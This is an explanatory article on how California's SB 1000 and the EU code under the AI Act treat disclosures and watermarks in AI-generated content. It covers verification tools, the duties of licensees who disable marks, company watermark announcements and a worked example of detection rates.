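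The new name, "disclosure verification tool", describes the tool more accurately. "AI detection tool" suggests something like OpenAI's detector for DALL·E 3, which examines the image itself for signs of the generator. A disclosure verification tool reads a mark that the provider has added. Even under the 2024 act, the tool had to show only whether the provider's own system had made or altered an item, and report any provenance data it found. Under SB 1000, the hidden disclosure must be compatible with the tool and identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

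California has chosen a tool that reads only hidden disclosures. Compared with a trained detector, it is likely to miss more altered fakes but wrongly flag fewer genuine photographs. If someone strips the disclosure from a fake photograph, the tool will find nothing, though a trained detector might still recognise the generator's style. False alarms should be rare because an ordinary photograph contains no such disclosure. According to TechInformed, the legislature's own findings describe provenance technology as "still developing".

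SB 1000 also deals with companies that license a generator and then disable its marks. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system. If the licensee does not report having done either, the provider must inform California's attorney general. But providers have no duty to look for violations. This procedure can work when a company licenses its generator to a known customer, but it can hardly work when thousands of anonymous people have downloaded the weights.

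### Fake news under the two laws

The California act does not cover text, so it would not require a company that offered a service like Grover to the public today to mark its articles or provide a detector. In the EU, the company would have to watermark the articles. A detector as good as Grover's would not be enough under the European code, and a company with one would not have to publish it.

The European deadline seems to have changed what providers do, though it is too early to say how well they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral announced text watermarks between August and 2 December, the day the grace period ended. These announcements show that the companies have built watermarks, but they do not show that the detectors work well enough to satisfy the law.

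The European Commission (2026) lists 95 organisations that have signed the provider section of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include Moonshot or Amazon, which made the best Chinese and American open-weight models of early December 2026. Companies can comply with the Act without signing, so the absence of these two does not show that they break it. Whether or not a developer signs, people who run its open-weight models themselves can leave out the watermark.

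These gaps limit what a reader can learn from a missing mark. Suppose 30% of a collection of articles are machine-written, and a watermark detector finds 80% of the marked articles and wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked ones. If 90% of the machine-written articles are marked, about 11% of the articles that pass the check are machine-written. But if most of the people generating articles are propagandists who avoid watermarked generators, perhaps only 20% of the machine-written articles are marked. Just over a quarter of the articles that pass would then be machine-written, close to the original 30%.
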